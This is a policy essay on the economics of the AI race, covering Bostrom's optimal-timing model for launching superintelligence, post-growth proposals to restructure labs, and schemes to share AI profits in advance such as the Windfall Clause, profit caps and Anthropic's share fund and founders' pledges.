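If AI could save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

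The simplest version includes only people alive today, who can expect to live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Even when launching is better than never launching, waiting for a safer launch can be better still. When Bostrom includes progress in safety research, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, except when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

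Bostrom's model has a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by more than 2 percentage points. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population. At that death rate, a reduction of little more than 0.6 points would justify waiting a year. Short delays would therefore probably do less harm than the model implies, although an enormous number of people would still die during them.

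Bostrom sums up the recommended timing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Labs would move quickly until they had the capability, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. Safety researchers would learn fastest during that pause, because they could study the real system. But competition would make it very hard to stop then, since rivals would be close behind and the lab would be near the rewards of full use. To pause, a lab would need a long lead or a rule that also bound its rivals.

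Abundance could help if it arrived early in medicine. If ordinary research or specialised AI were about to cut the death rate from ageing by 90%, most people alive today could wait decades for a safer superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that launching after 50 years might then make sense. This is perhaps the best case for abundance, because such medical progress would reduce what people lose by waiting.

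Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone who might be born later, and the preface to its online version says that an overall judgement would have to consider other factors too. Counting those people could change the answer completely. In Jones's model, if society gives the distant future nearly full weight and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero even if consumption becomes infinite. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

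The case against delay is strongest for people who are old, sick or poor, and anyone who proposes a long pause should have an answer for them. It is a much weaker justification for the current race, because Bostrom picks the best launch date by weighing lives lost by waiting against lives lost in a catastrophe, while a racing lab chooses its speed partly to beat its rivals.

### Changing the economy first

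Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop pursuing growth in output and instead aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that competition for profit pushes labs away from safety, and that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth might pursue growth at humanity's expense.

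The race models support the claim about competition. The claim about what AI would learn is weaker, because labs train models to predict text and complete tasks, and nobody rewards a model for raising GDP. Demand from businesses does influence which tasks labs choose, but that is weak evidence that an AI would come to value growth for its own sake.

O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main labs into collectively owned nonprofits. They also see a strong argument for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They suggest limiting the energy or computing power AI uses, and prefer specialised tools under human direction to agents that act by themselves.

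Their idea of "enough" resembles Jones's bounded formula, in which even infinite consumption raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7. People who see life that way have little reason to gamble for more. A limit on computing power could also work as a common rule that would bind labs whatever their owners wanted.

But O'Neill and colleagues treat the race as one between companies, and organisations without shareholders race too. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. O'Neill and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's remark about letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb in support of nationalisation. But the government programme that built the bomb was racing Germany, and it continued after Germany surrendered.

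Nationalising the American labs would end the competition between them but might intensify competition with China. An international laboratory would do better if every country able to compete joined it and shared the results. Timing is also a problem, because countries would probably need decades to give up growth as a goal, and the labs expect to build far more powerful systems much sooner.

### Sharing the prize in advance

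A more modest approach leaves the economy as it is and reduces what the winner keeps. In the three-lab example, the labs would have to give up just over a quarter of the prize of 40 to stop the race.

A scheme's design matters as much as the amount. A 50% tax on everything a lab earns would halve its gain from speeding up, from 4 to 2, but would also halve the profits it stands to lose in a catastrophe. If its owners fear losing only profits, the lab's expected loss falls from 3 to 1.5 and it still races. Such a tax makes a lab more careful only if its owners also fear losing something else, such as their lives. To slow the race reliably, a scheme has to narrow the gap between what the winner and the losers get.

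Gan's model, in which the prize is half of what the labs stand to earn, gives a similar result. If the labs agreed to divide half of the prize equally, whoever won, only a quarter of the total would depend on winning. That should have the same effect as halving the importance of a head start, which lowered the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If the labs gave the money to the public instead, they would have to donate two thirds of the prize for the same effect, because donations also reduce what they would lose in a catastrophe. But a profit-sharing agreement between rivals would face the same antitrust problems as a joint pause.

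Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the best-known plan of this kind, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Signing costs little as long as such profits seem unlikely, so companies might agree before they know which of them will earn the profits.

If the clause took half of any annual profit above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion), a lab that made $2.2 trillion would give up $550 billion, or a quarter of its profit. In the three-lab example, the clause would therefore affect the race only if labs expected even larger profits. To change behaviour at smaller profits, it would need a much lower threshold and would have to bind every leading lab, and courts would have to enforce it against a company that had become extremely powerful.

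A profit cap denies investors any returns above a limit. OpenAI's original cap was too high to reduce the potential payoff much, and the company later removed it. An effective cap would have to be far lower, cover founders and employees as well as investors, and be impossible for the company to remove. It would also have to apply to rival labs, because investors could otherwise move their money to a lab without a cap.

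Anthropic plans to start a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the fund, the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations would together devote roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

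At the listing price, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $75 billion. A stake that size could do a lot of good, but it would hardly change the company's incentives. If Anthropic's value rose by half and the fund's stake grew from 5% to 7%, the other shareholders' combined stake would still be worth 47% more than before. The fund would also gain when Anthropic beat its rivals, so whoever ran it would have a financial reason to want the company to win.

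The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is much larger relative to what they own. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the pledge at $112 billion after the listing. The founders can withdraw the pledge (Canelakes, 2026). Even if they keep it, it works like a flat tax, reducing what they would gain by winning and what they would lose in a crash by the same proportion. And if they care about what the donated money achieves, winning is worth as much to them as it was before the pledge.

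These pledges would do more for safety if they were irrevocable and the money went into a fund with equal stakes in all the leading labs. Such a fund would have no reason to favor one lab over another. But it would need enough votes to influence how fast the labs moved, and competition authorities would probably object to one owner having that much control over rivals.

A government could own the labs directly. If one government controlled all three labs in the example, it would slow them down, because it would gain nothing when one overtook another and would count the whole loss of 9 that each lab's speed imposes on the three. A passive public stake, such as a sovereign wealth fund with non-voting shares, would give citizens income but would not change how fast the labs moved. It might also make a government reluctant to regulate companies that helped fund its budget.

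None of these schemes applies to labs in other countries unless their governments take part. A treaty could promise each country a share of the wealth from AI, whoever built it first, which would reduce the economic reason for states to race. It would do much less to keep a government that feared military defeat from racing, because the money wouldn't protect it from a rival's weapons.
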